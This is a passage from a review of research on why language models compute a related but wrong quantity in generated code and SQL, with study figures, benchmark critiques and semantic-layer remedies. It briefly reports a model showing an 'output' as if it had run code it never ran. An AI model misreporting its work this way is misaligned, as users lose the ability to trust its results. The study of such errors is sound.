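Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They used GPT-5 to change one element of each task's reference solution and then rewrite the task to match. Some of the changes replace one quantity with a related one, such as a standard deviation with a variance, or a sum with a maximum. In one task, the original function turns 8 into the binary string `1000`, and the altered function returns the digits in reverse, `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed the original task but failed the altered one.

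A model might do worse on the altered tasks only because GPT-5's wording differs from the benchmark's, so the researchers also had GPT-5 reword each original task without changing its meaning. The table shows the share of tasks that one of their models, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved in each form. MBPP+ consists of simple Python exercises, while BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use many software libraries.

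| Benchmark | Original | Reworded, same meaning | One element changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

Changing the meaning lowered the score far more than changing the wording on the harder benchmark. On the easier one it did not lower the score, at least for this model, although smaller models in the same family did worse. The type of change also mattered. When one component replaced another, such as maximum replacing sum, a 14-billion-parameter model lost 5% of its score on the simple exercises and 30% on the harder tasks.

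Familiarity may not explain all of the fall on BigCodeBench. Four programmers judged 79% of the altered tasks to be about as difficult as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. The researchers had to write new tests for the altered tasks, whereas the reworded tasks kept the old tests. If the new tests were stricter, they would also have lowered the scores.

To find out whether the models were falling back on the old solution, Zhang and colleagues combined two measurements in a "Harmful Memorization Index":

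index = similarity to the original solution × relative drop in score

If a model's score falls by 40% and its code has an average similarity of 0.25 to the original solutions, the index is 0.10. A high value requires both a large drop and code that resembles the original solution. It doesn't establish that the model computed the original quantity, because the correct new solution usually resembles the original too. A more direct check would be to run each failed program on the original task and see whether it passes. This should be easy on MBPP+, where the altered tasks use the same test inputs as the originals.

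The index also changed with training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate reference solutions and, separately, to produce code that passes tests, using reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the model's score on original tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but it also raised the index from 0.07 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning gave a score of 26.8% and an index of 0.08. The higher index is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because most of the rise came from the similarity, which doubled from 0.19 to 0.41, while the relative drop in score grew only from 37% to 44%.

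In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave 865 programming tasks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and examined the 114 that every model failed. They recorded 45 instances of "wrong problem mapping", where a model treats a task as a different kind of problem. In one task, the program must decide whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair inside another. All six models treated this as the textbook problem of checking whether brackets balance, and wrote code that returned "true" at the first sign of nesting. Such a program would return "true" for `[[]` because a pair closes inside an open bracket, but the correct answer is "false" because the outer bracket never closes.

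This is the clearest documented case of models solving a familiar problem instead of the one requested. However, the 45 instances come from tasks chosen because every model failed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the mistake occurs in ordinary work. The models are also older than current ones.

Sharifloo and colleagues also noticed that a stronger model can be more prone to this than a weaker one. In a task that required looping through the addresses in a network, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special addresses that programmers conventionally leave out. Llama-3.3-70B included every address, as the prompt had asked, and passed. On that benchmark Llama failed 101 of 148 tasks and Claude failed 109, although Claude did better on the other three benchmarks. Following the usual practice helps unless the user wants something else. A model that is good at accounting might likewise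 use the standard definition of net revenue when a manager has defined it differently.

*When Words Change the Model* (2025) reports a similar result in constraint programming, in which the programmer states the rules a solution must satisfy and leaves the search to a solver. The researchers kept the underlying problem the same and changed only the story, for example by describing a Sudoku as a problem of placing chess pieces. Models sometimes produced wrong or incomplete rules for the disguised versions, apparently because they relied on familiar templates. The new stories misled them much less when the description included explicit algebra. For the shop, that suggests writing "net revenue = gross_amount − discount − refund" in the request instead of relying on the name.

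### A request that loses influence

In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Attention is divided among more tokens as the code gets longer, so the user's request may have less effect. The model could start writing code for the right quantity and gradually shift to a related one.

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured what share of the attention weight in the last layer of five code models went to the prompt at each step. The share fell steadily over the first 400 tokens of output. A second method, which estimates how strongly each token affects the output, gave a similar curve. They also found that incorrect programs were about 60% longer on average than correct ones, and were longer at every level of difficulty.

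Some of this decline is unavoidable. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model weights all tokens equally, the prompt's share of the total weight falls from 100% at the start to 20% after 400 tokens of output, even though each prompt token still counts as much as any other. The difference in length also does not show that long outputs cause errors, because misunderstanding a task may itself lead a model to write more code.

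The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Selective Prompt Anchoring increases the influence of the request without retraining the model. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, known as a logit. The method calculates these scores twice, once normally and once with placeholders in place of the request. The difference between the two shows what the request contributes, and the method enlarges that difference:

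new score = score without request + ω × (score with request − score without request)

When ω is 1, the scores don't change. Suppose the model has written `SUM(gross_amount` and the two leading candidates are a closing bracket, which would end the sum, and a minus sign, which would begin a subtraction. Normally the bracket scores 2.0 and the minus sign 1.8, so the model closes the sum and returns gross revenue. Without the request, the bracket still scores 2.0 but the minus sign scores only 0.6. The request therefore adds 1.2 to the minus sign's score and nothing to the bracket's. With ω at 1.25, the value that Tian and Zhang found to work well across their models, the minus sign scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 1.2 = 2.1. The bracket stays at 2.0, so the model begins the subtraction.

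Anchoring the request raised scores for models of very different sizes. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which went from 75.6% to 88.5% on HumanEval. In one example, a small model sorted a list by the names of the numbers instead of their values, and anchoring the request corrected the error. The average gains on two harder benchmarks, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, were only 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points. The researchers point out that the method can help a model that has overlooked part of the request, but not one that can't solve the task.

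The main results also benefited from access to the benchmark's tests. The method ran only after the first program had failed one of them, so it could rarely spoil a correct answer. Without the tests, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points instead of about 7. That is still a real improvement, but a user who asks for net revenue usually has no test that would fail if the query returned gross revenue instead.

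It is also unclear whether the gains come from reversing the decline in attention. They were much larger for long prompts (11.7 points) than for short ones (1.1 points), which Tian and Zhang take as confirmation. But the models solved only 30.8% of tasks with long prompts, compared with 74.3% with short ones, so there was more room to improve. Emphasizing the request might also help from the first token, before any decline. Surprisingly, emphasizing only the words that human programmers had marked as important helped less than emphasizing the whole description.

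Fading attention is an unlikely explanation for the shop's query, because the model writes `gross_amount` right after `SELECT SUM(`, when there is hardly any output to draw attention away from the request. It is more plausible for a long program, or for an agent that has run dozens of queries since it read the question. The models in this experiment were also small by current standards, and the method requires access to their internal scores, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

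### How an early choice carries forward

Whatever its cause, a wrong first choice is likely to persist because a model chooses each token based on the request and everything it has already written. Once `SUM(gross_amount)` is in the query, it influences what the model writes next. If the manager also wants the figures by region, the model will probably group the gross totals by region and rank them, which puts North first. Each later step is consistent with the earlier ones, so the code looks coherent.

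The explanation at the end provides little independent evidence that the query was right. If the query's heading is `net_revenue` and its result is 1,000, the model writes "Net revenue was 1,000", which matches both even if the query calculated a different quantity. In some cases the model has not seen a result at all. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which a model supplied Python code and then displayed an "output" as if it had run the code.

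Tian and Zhang hypothesize that errors spread in this way, and that emphasizing the request helps because it makes the model rely less on its own earlier output. One could test this by giving a model the first half of a query, with either the right or the wrong column already in place, and measuring how often it corrects the wrong one. A model that reasons before answering, or an agent that inspects its results, has more chances to revise its work, but its later reasoning also builds on what it wrote first.

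### Answering instead of asking

When a manager requests only "revenue", the model could respond with a question about which kind, but training may discourage this. If most of the example responses used in training are direct answers, the model learns to answer directly, and a benchmark that gives credit only for correct results scores a clarifying question as zero, the same as a wrong guess.

There are many examples of models answering without the information they need. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* describes users asking for programs to extract data from websites the model could not open. The model sometimes invented names for the page's elements and noted that the actual names would depend on the site. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many benchmark prompts left out details that the tests then checked, such as the column names in an output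 file. Models filled in reasonable names and failed the tests.

These examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not that training produced it. Instructions alone can stop a model from asking a question. Kanchinadam and colleagues, for instance, told their models to respond only with an SQL statement, which is sensible for an experiment but prevents the models from asking anything. Zhang and colleagues compared two training methods, but neither rewarded a model for asking, so the comparison doesn't show whether training is the cause either. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with such a reward and one without, and give both the same open requests.

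### Telling the causes apart

When the request is clear and the data is available, a similar name or a familiar formula seems the most likely cause of a substitution. In long programs, the request may also have lost influence over what the model writes. If the company has its own unwritten definition of the quantity, the model's lack of that definition is enough to explain the error.

When a request can be read in more than one way, the habit of answering would explain why the model doesn't ask which reading is meant, and familiarity may explain which one it picks. That would fit the film-rental example, in which all four models picked the same reading. When the data is missing, the model can substitute a column with a similar name, and the habit of answering makes it more likely to do that than to decline. These explanations are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, and the experiments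 above did not compare the three situations.

Three simple changes to the shop's prompt would help separate the causes. The table shows what to expect for the number of wrong totals under each cause.

| Proposed cause | Add the definition to the schema | Rename the column | Move the request to just before the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing definition | Fewer errors | Fewer only if the new name supplies the definition | No change |
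| Misleading name | Possibly fewer | Fewer with a clearer name, more with a closer match | Little change |
| Familiar version | Little change if the definition is unusual | Little change | Little change |
| Request loses influence | Little change | No change | Fewer errors |
| Answering instead of asking | Fewer errors on open requests | No change | No change |

A definition of net revenue should go with the schema, because placing it directly before the query would repeat the words "net revenue" there and so also strengthen the request. For the second change, `gross_amount` could be renamed `revenue` while a note still describes it as sales before discounts and refunds. If gross totals then become more common, the new name must be the cause, because the model has the same information as before.

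Familiarity needs an extra test because none of the three changes should remove it. If the schema defined the shop's net revenue as sales minus refunds, with discounts treated as a marketing cost, the right answer would be 870. A model that still returned 800 would have used the more common formula despite the definition. To separate the effect of a missing definition from the habit of answering without asking, the prompt could invite the model to ask a question if the definition is missing. Each version would need many runs, because the same prompt can produce a gross query one time and a net query the next.

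## How often does it happen?

Nobody seems to have measured the overall rate at which models substitute one quantity for another. That would take a representative sample of the requests people make, a trusted answer to each, and someone to read every wrong program and work out what it computes instead. Existing studies do parts of this, mostly for broader categories of error.

The papers' percentages also have different denominators. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, five of them through a substitution. The rate is 5% of the answers, or 25% of the errors. A manager cares about the first figure, but most papers give the second, which can rise as models improve. If the next model makes ten errors and four are substitutions, the number of substitutions falls from five to four, but their share of the errors rises from 25% to 40%.

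Kim and Huang's test of financial lookups comes closest to measuring the rate directly. Their best setup fetched a similar but incorrect series on nine of 500 questions, or 1.8%. Adding the 29 date errors would raise this to at most 7.6%. But the model wrote no code, so it had no formula or join to get wrong. In Tomitsuka and colleagues' test, 62% of the runs undercounted the couriers' location reports in the same way, but this was a single question with an unusual trap. Any average rate would depend heavily on how many such questions the sample contained.

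### General programs

Liu and colleagues, who define code hallucination most narrowly, counted their cases by hand. They gave five models 624 tasks: 164 from HumanEval and 460 from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions taken from real Python and Java projects. The models were GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder. Each wrote one program per task, 3,120 in all. Two people labelled each program independently and settled disagreements by discussing them with more experienced colleagues.

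Liu and colleagues found 1,212 hallucinated snippets in 1,134 of the programs. A snippet is the part of a program that contains the conflict, and one program can have several. The table gives the larger categories and a few small ones relevant to substitutions. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions and examples, because Liu and colleagues didn't count substitutions.

| Category | Share of snippets | Programs that still passed the tests | Could it be a substitution? |
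|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour conflicts with the request | 35.40% | 7.5% | Yes, for example multiplying instead of summing |
| Data conflicts with the request | 4.21% | 2.0% | Sometimes; the category covers wrong values and formats |
| Undefined variable | 16.91% | 0.5% | Rarely, because the program usually crashes |
| Wrong knowledge of a library or project | 25.99% | 4.8% | Sometimes, though it also includes references to things that don't exist |
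| Wrong knowledge of an algorithm | 4.95% | 33.3% | Sometimes |
| Wrong knowledge of computer theory | 2.31% | 0% | Yes, as in the XOR example below |
| Wrong knowledge of mathematics or natural science | 1.40% | 0% | Probably, if the model uses the wrong formula |

The first two rows are the "requirement conflicts", the category closest to substitution. They make up 39.60% of the snippets, or about 480. Those snippets affect at most 15.4% of the programs, the share if each one was in a different program.

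Many of the 480 are not substitutions. If a task asks for the message "SUCCESS" and the program returns "OK", that is a data conflict, but no quantity has changed. In another example, the task states that `register_value` is a key in a dictionary, which stores each value under a key, such as a price under a product's name. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B wrote code that treated it as a value. Liu and colleagues suspect that the word "value" in the variable's name caused the error. The example supports the idea that a name can outweigh what the request says, but it is only loosely a substitution because a search for a key among the values will normally find nothing.

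Some substitutions are counted in other categories, so the 15.4% is not an upper limit either. One task asked for the XOR of two strings of binary digits, an operation that gives 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match. CodeLlama-7B's program tested only whether both digits were 1, so it treated a pair of zeros like a pair of different digits. That looks like a substitution of one logical operation for another, but Liu and colleagues count it as wrong knowledge of computer theory.

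Their definition also leaves out incomplete programs and errors of reasoning. Of the 1,962 programs that failed the tests, 899 contained no hallucination by that definition. A query that subtracts the discounts but omits the refunds could easily be in that group. The function that finds the longest common substring instead of the longest common subsequence could be too, since a reader has to follow the loop to see the error.

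Only 7.5% of the programs with a behaviour conflict passed the benchmarks' tests. A manager without such tests would receive the same errors as if they were ordinary answers.

#### What the rate depends on

The number of hallucinated snippets varied widely with the type of task, from 21 per 100 programs on HumanEval to 39 on the Python part of CoderEval and 51 on the Java part. HumanEval's functions stand alone, whereas those in CoderEval often rely on other code in their project. The researchers left that code out of the prompts, which explains some of the difference.

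Hallucinated code also became more common as prompts became more complex. The labellers rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 3, according to questions such as whether they had to read it more than once. Longer prompts seemed to help at first, perhaps because they explained more, but beyond about 350 tokens the hallucination rate rose. Most of the effect of length disappeared when the researchers compared prompts of equal complexity.

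The labellers blamed an ambiguous or incomplete requirement in only 1.90% of cases. Their example of ambiguity is a request to merge two lists of numbers, where `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]` could become `[1, 2, 3, 4]` or, added item by item, `[4, 6]`. The low figure probably reflects how benchmarks are written more than how users ask for things. People who write benchmark tasks try to make them clear, because a test can accept only the answers its author had in mind, while a manager who asks for "revenue" hasn't made that effort.

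Behaviour conflicts were the most common kind of hallucination in the code of four of the five models. In DeepSeek-R1's code they came third, and there were fewer hallucinations overall. R1 was the only one of the five trained specifically to reason before it answers, and Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that better reasoning helps a model stick to the request. That is plausible, but R1 also has 671 billion parameters, while the three smallest models have between 1.3 and 7 billion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size. However, CodeLlama-7B produced more hallucinations than the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

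#### A second count, and the age of both

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* uses the same 230 Python tasks from CoderEval with six models, including GPT-3.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every task. Conflicts with the task's requirements made up 43.53% of the hallucinations. In most of these conflicts, 36.66% of all hallucinations, the code violated functional requirements, which specify what it is supposed to do. The other conflicts involved requirements such as security and speed.

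The 36.66% is very close to the 35.40% that Liu and colleagues give for behaviour conflicts, but it includes missing functionality, which Liu and colleagues exclude. In the second study's example, the task was to handle a local time according to a given time zone, and the program from the model PanGu-α ignored the zone. A program like that could return a valid time that is several hours off.

Here too, some substitutions fall under a different category, misuse of ready-made functions. It makes up 20.41% of the hallucinations and includes choosing a function that does a similar job but doesn't suit the case. All these percentages are shares of hallucinations, so they don't show how many programs had a given fault.

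Both studies tested models that few people would now choose for serious work. In the second study, GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 10.4% of its attempts, and none of the other five models did better than about 3%. When almost every program fails, the mix of errors is weak evidence about the errors of a model that usually succeeds. In Liu and colleagues' study, even R1 averaged only 48%. Substitutions may have become rarer since then, because newer models follow instructions better. They may also make up a larger share of the errors that remain, because an agent that runs its own code will notice a crash but can easily miss a wrong total. Both changes may have happened, but we can't tell from either study's count.

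### Database queries

The largest count for text-to-SQL is in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues. They used Spider and BIRD to test four text-to-SQL systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and examined 4,602 wrong queries by hand. Three of them labelled the errors independently and then compared their labels, which took about 840 hours. They sorted the errors into 27 types, according to the edit that would correct the query.

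Semantic errors made up 30.9% of the errors. Another 26.0% were faults that someone could spot without knowing the question, such as a column that doesn't exist or a division that drops the decimals. If each system wrote one query per question, the experiment produced 12,340 queries, and about 37% of them were wrong. If each wrong query had one error, semantic errors affected roughly 12% of all queries. An unknown share of those errors were substitutions.

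They would also occur outside it, because faults that a reader can see in the code are not always faults that the database reports. Shen and colleagues found several cases of this in SQLite, the database program that both benchmarks use. If a query puts a name in quotation marks and no column has that name, SQLite can read the name as a piece of text. Suppose a model misremembers the shop's columns and writes:

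```sql
SELECT SUM(gross_amount - "discounts" - "refunds") AS net_revenue
FROM orders                                   -- 1,000 in SQLite
```

The actual column names are `discount` and `refund`, so most databases would reject this query. By default, however, SQLite treats the unknown names as text, counts text as zero in a subtraction, and returns the gross total. The query looks more convincing than the original gross query because it contains both subtractions. Shen and colleagues' scheme would classify the mistake as a schema error, not a semantic one.

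Two real examples from Shen and colleagues ran without an error message but changed the scope of the answer. One query connected two tables through a column called `disp_id`, which the inner table didn't have. SQLite used the column from a table in the outer query instead, which made the condition true for every row, so the filter had no effect. The other query looked for the Italian name of the set that contains a certain trading card. The card is in two sets, but the query used `=` where it needed `IN`, so SQLite compared only the first set. Shen and colleagues classify the first mistake as a schema error and the second as a logic error.

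#### The same benchmark, sorted differently

Two other groups have sorted failures on BIRD, and their results depend heavily on the categories used. Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark, did the first analysis. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* reports that they attributed 41.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors to connecting the question to the wrong tables or columns, and another 40.8% to misunderstanding the database's content. The latter category includes invented columns, so it contains many queries that fail visibly.

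The second is in *PV-SQL* (2026), which presents a text-to-SQL agent. It covers failed queries from six models and attributes 33.9% of them to "synthesis errors", such as leaving out a condition that the question states. It separates these from misreadings of the question and misreadings of the database. GPT-4o classified the errors, and the researchers agreed with 88 of the 100 classifications they checked by hand.

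The figures of 30.9%, 33.9% and 41.6% are similar but measure different things. For example, Li and colleagues would probably say the shop's gross query was linked to the wrong column. In *PV-SQL* it could be a misreading of the question or a synthesis error, depending on why one thinks the model left out the subtractions. Shen and colleagues would most likely call it a semantic error.

### Newer models on an astronomer's database

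The astronomy study, by Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, has the advantage of more recent models and questions from real specialists. They work with ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that processes alerts from a telescope survey. Its database has 25 tables and 304 columns. The team collected 110 questions, mostly from ten astronomers, and an SQL expert wrote the reference queries. The final test used 52 of the questions, of which 32 were simple, ten medium and ten hard. Difficulty depended mainly on how many tables and nested queries the answer needed.

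The questions mostly ask for lists of objects and their properties, so Estévez and colleagues scored rows and columns separately. They counted the rows as right only if the result contained exactly the expected objects. They counted the columns as right if all the expected ones were present, even if the model had added more. They ran 13 models ten times each. The table shows how often five of these models failed with the team's step-by-step method and one attempt to repair any query that produced an error.

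| Model | Wrong rows: simple | Medium | Hard | Missing columns: simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 56% | 41% | 6% | 28% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 50% | 63% | 9% | 20% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 60% | 60% | 9% | 19% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 13% | 56% | 72% | 10% | 17% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 73% | 78% | 18% | 30% | 61% |

The best model was nearly always right on simple questions, but on medium ones, which may need only two or three tables, none of the 13 models returned the right rows more than half the time. This suggests that a low error rate on easy requests is a poor guide to the error rate on harder ones.

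On the medium questions, Opus 4.6 included all the right columns in 72% of its answers but found exactly the right rows in only 44%. A model can pick columns by recognizing which properties the astronomer mentioned, but to get the rows right it has to find the correct joins and apply every condition together. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a wrong scope or a bad join should be more common than a wrong column. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, however, because a model could return two similar columns, one of them irrelevant, and still get full marks for columns.

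These failure rates don't measure how often substitution happens. A list that misses one object out of hundreds counts as wrong rows, just like a list of the wrong kind of object. Some failures were also visible to the user, because the database stops any query that takes more than two minutes. For Opus 4.6, almost all the execution errors left after the repair step were timeouts. The semantic errors remained because the repair step starts only when the database reports an error.

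The figures for medium and hard questions are also imprecise, because each group has ten questions and a single question moves the result by ten percentage points. The column score for Opus 4.6 on hard questions differs between the main results table and the abstract. The table gives 0.31, which is the 69% failure rate above, while the abstract gives 0.49, which would mean 51%.

Ordinary users might see more errors than this, because the researchers supplied extra information with some questions. For instance, they converted calendar dates into the day numbers that astronomers use and added coordinates.

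### Why the counts are unreliable

All the text-to-SQL figures above are based on comparing a generated query with a reference query. This comparison can pass a wrong query by coincidence, and it can fail a correct one when the reference is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 30 of its queries are wrong, but five of those return the expected result by coincidence. Another 15 queries are correct but fail because the reference is wrong. The benchmark reports 40 failures, of which only 25 are the model's errors. Researchers who sort these failures have to set aside the 15 correct queries, or they will invent faults for them. They never see the five wrong queries that passed. Substitutions are probably overrepresented among those five, because a nearby quantity is more likely than an unrelated one to equal the expected result.

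The fifteen bad references in this example may be too few. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 52.8% of 498 questions checked from BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions with public reference queries in a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. Its creators had already corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and another 5% in a second. Another paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gives the same rate for BIRD and a slightly higher one, 66.1%, for Spider 2.0-Snow.

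An AI agent built to find the faults ran test queries against the database and wrote a report on each question. Human SQL experts then made the final decisions, and on BIRD they confirmed 83% of the agent's reports. The agent may also have missed some faults, since it found only about 86% of those listed in an earlier audit by a team at Arcwise. That audit had put the error rate for the same questions at 32.3%.

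Jin and colleagues use "error" broadly, to cover reference queries that don't match the question, misunderstandings of the data, missing knowledge of the subject, and ambiguous questions. So the 52.8% doesn't mean more than half of the reference queries return a wrong answer. An ambiguous question may have a sensible reference query, but the benchmark still marks other reasonable readings as wrong.

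Some of the faulty references contain substitutions that people made. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The reference query uses the column for "K-12" enrolment, which also includes kindergarten. The notes given to the model even state that grades 1 through 12 "means K-12". A model therefore gets the point if it makes the same substitution and can lose it if it leaves out the kindergarten children.

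One question in Spider 2.0-Snow is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. Its reference query swaps the two numbers, so it searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

The astronomy study may contain a similar slip. One of its sample questions concerns objects first classified between 17 and 21 August 2024, but the hint supplied to the model gives these dates as day numbers 60173 and 60177, which fall in August 2023. The correct number for 17 August 2024 is 60539. This may only be a misprint in the paper. But if the reference query uses the same numbers, a model that converted the dates correctly would return different objects and be marked wrong.

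#### What happened when researchers fixed the questions

To see how much these faults matter, Jin and colleagues picked 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected them by hand, and retested all 16 open-source agents from the benchmark's public ranking. The agents' scores changed by −7% to +31% relative to their original scores, and some agents moved up or down by as many as nine places. The ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with the ranking on the original versions (0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order).

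The largest gain described is for an agent called CHESS, which rose from seventh place to first after the corrections, as its score went from 62% to 81%. Its apparent failures fell by half, from 38 to 19 out of 100. This is a net figure, since some answers may also have gone from right to wrong.

CHESS was also one of the four systems in Shen and colleagues' count, although it may have run on a different model there. They judged queries against the original reference queries. If the effect was similar, many of the 4,602 queries they counted as wrong were correct, or were wrong for a different reason than the comparison suggested. The 30.9% for semantic errors could then be too high or too low, depending on how they labelled such cases. The rough figure of 12% of all queries is even less certain, because it also depends on the total number of failures.

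A sample of 100 questions is small, so the exact size of these changes would vary with another sample, but their general scale matters more here. When corrections can halve an agent's failures, a difference of a few points between two categories of error means very little. Counts based on human labels, such as those of Liu and colleagues, are less prone to this problem because a person read each program. But the labellers also saw the benchmark's reference solutions and test results, so a wrong reference solution could have misled them too.

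### The figures side by side

The counts that come closest to measuring substitution cover narrow tasks, while the counts that cover more kinds of task are for wider categories of error. The first two rows of the table are the most direct, but each comes from a single test, and the two tests differ too much for their results to be treated as the ends of a range.

| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Rate | Distance from substitution |
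|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Huang | Claude Opus 4.5, their best setup | Answers with a similar but incorrect financial series | 1.8% of answers | Close, but the model looked figures up and wrote no code |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | 14 models, 47 combinations | Runs that counted stored location reports instead of sent ones | 62% of runs | A direct count, for one question with a trap |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and three small models | Snippets that conflict with the request | 39.60% of hallucinations; at most 15.4% of programs | Includes other conflicts and leaves out incomplete formulas |
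| *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* | GPT-3.5 and five small models | Violations of functional requirements | 36.66% of hallucinations | Wider, because it includes any missing function |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in four systems | Semantic errors in SQL | 30.9% of errors | Wider, but misses silent errors in other categories |
| *PV-SQL* | Six models | Synthesis errors in SQL, sorted by GPT-4o | 33.9% of failed tasks | Overlaps with substitution |
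| Estévez and colleagues | 13 models; figures for Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers with the wrong rows | 3% of simple, 56% of medium and 41% of hard questions | Much wider; includes timeouts and lists with one object missing |
| Jin and colleagues | None; they checked the benchmarks | Questions with a faulty reference, hint or wording | 52.8% for BIRD, 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow | Measures the answer key, which contains substitutions of its own |

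## Does writing the definitions down prevent it?

When a model lacks a company's definition of net revenue, the obvious remedy is to give it a written one. Companies do this with a *semantic layer*, a set of definitions that connects business terms to the data. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends that this layer include the terms people can use, the accepted formula for each measure, and the joins and filters a query may contain. In most tests, models given these definitions are substantially more accurate but still get many answers wrong.

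### A document or a program

Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe two forms of semantic layer. One is a document in ordinary language that goes into the prompt along with the schema. The shop's might read:

```text
Net revenue is gross_amount - discount - refund, summed over all orders.
Subtract a refund in the month of the original order.
If someone asks for "revenue" without saying which kind, use net revenue.
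```

Suppose the manager asks for net revenue by region. The model has the question, the schema and the document, and writes the whole query itself. If it applies the document's first line, the query returns 410 for the South and 390 for the North. But the model can still write `SUM(gross_amount)`, and the database would run that query as before.

The other form is a program. Someone defines each measure in a file, shown here in a simplified format:

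```yaml
metrics:
  net_revenue:
    table: orders
    expression: SUM(gross_amount - discount - refund)
    group_by: [region]
  gross_revenue:
    table: orders
    expression: SUM(gross_amount)
    group_by: [region]
```

The model no longer writes SQL. It sends the program a short request for `net_revenue` grouped by `region`, and the program builds the query:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(gross_amount - discount - refund) AS net_revenue
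FROM orders
GROUP BY region
```

The formula is the same every time. If the model requests a measure that isn't in the file, such as `profit`, the program returns an error message.

A substitution is still possible, because the model can request `gross_revenue` by mistake, and the program will then compute gross revenue correctly. But the manager is more likely to notice, because in this design the program uses the measure's name as the heading, so the column would be headed `gross_revenue`.

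Some systems fall between the two forms. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes an agent that compiles the definitions into SQL fragments, which it uses as evidence for its answer.

### Early evidence

BIRD's questions come with a sentence of "evidence" that may explain a term, a calculation or a value in the data. According to figures quoted by Rumiantsau and Fokeev, these sentences raised GPT-4's score from 34.88% to 54.89% and human experts' from 72.37% to 92.96%. However, *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that ChatGPT gained little or did worse when it also had to reason step by step.

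This is weaker evidence for semantic layers than it appears. Each sentence comes with the question it helps to answer, whereas a company must write its definitions before it knows what people will ask. The sentences also contain more than definitions. *SEED* (2025), which presents a way to generate them automatically, divides them into four kinds and argues that three could be worked out from the database and its documentation. Only the fourth, how to do a calculation, closely resembles the shop's formula for net revenue.

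The largest gain comes from Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*. Most of them worked at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which keeps reports of side effects in a database of more than 500 tables. They had GPT-4 write a query for each of 60 requests from old user logs. With the schema alone, five queries passed (8.3%). Adding a document by the company's safety-data experts raised that to 47 (78.3%).

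One request asked for the number of follow-up letters sent to patients. The database stores letters as attachments rather than in their own table, and a follow-up letter is one whose `CLASSIFICATION` field contains the text "FU Attempt". GPT-4 could not work out this rule from the schema, but the document stated it.

The schema-only score was probably so low because GPT-4 saw only a small part of the schema, which was a 290-page file. For each request, the system retrieved only the seven most relevant pieces, of up to 1,000 characters each, so GPT-4 may often not have seen the right table. Painter and colleagues tested this by cutting the schema down to 33 essential tables without adding the document. Only six queries passed, but another 24 needed no more than two small corrections, up from eight. So finding the right tables was part of the difficulty, and the written rules seem to account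 for much of the remaining gain.

The researchers had chosen those 33 tables from the reference queries. The document also covered 33 essential tables, and if they were the same ones, it was partly tailored to the test. The published p-values appear to come from tests of whether the results varied with the difficulty of the request, rather than whether the document helped, but a rise from five passes to 47 is unlikely to be due to chance.

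*Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (2024) found no gain from written rules on 37 questions about MIT's data warehouse. The score was 40% with or without them. However, a query counted as correct if it used the right tables, so the test could not have detected better formulas.

### A retail company with and without the document

Rumiantsau and Fokeev's own test is the most direct one with recent models. They used a Microsoft sample database that describes a fictional retailer in 25 tables, and wrote 100 questions about it, one of which they dropped because its reference query needed too much memory. Each model answered the other 99 twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of 8,969 characters. Each time, the model had one attempt and could not run its query before answering.

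| Model | Schema only | With the document | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

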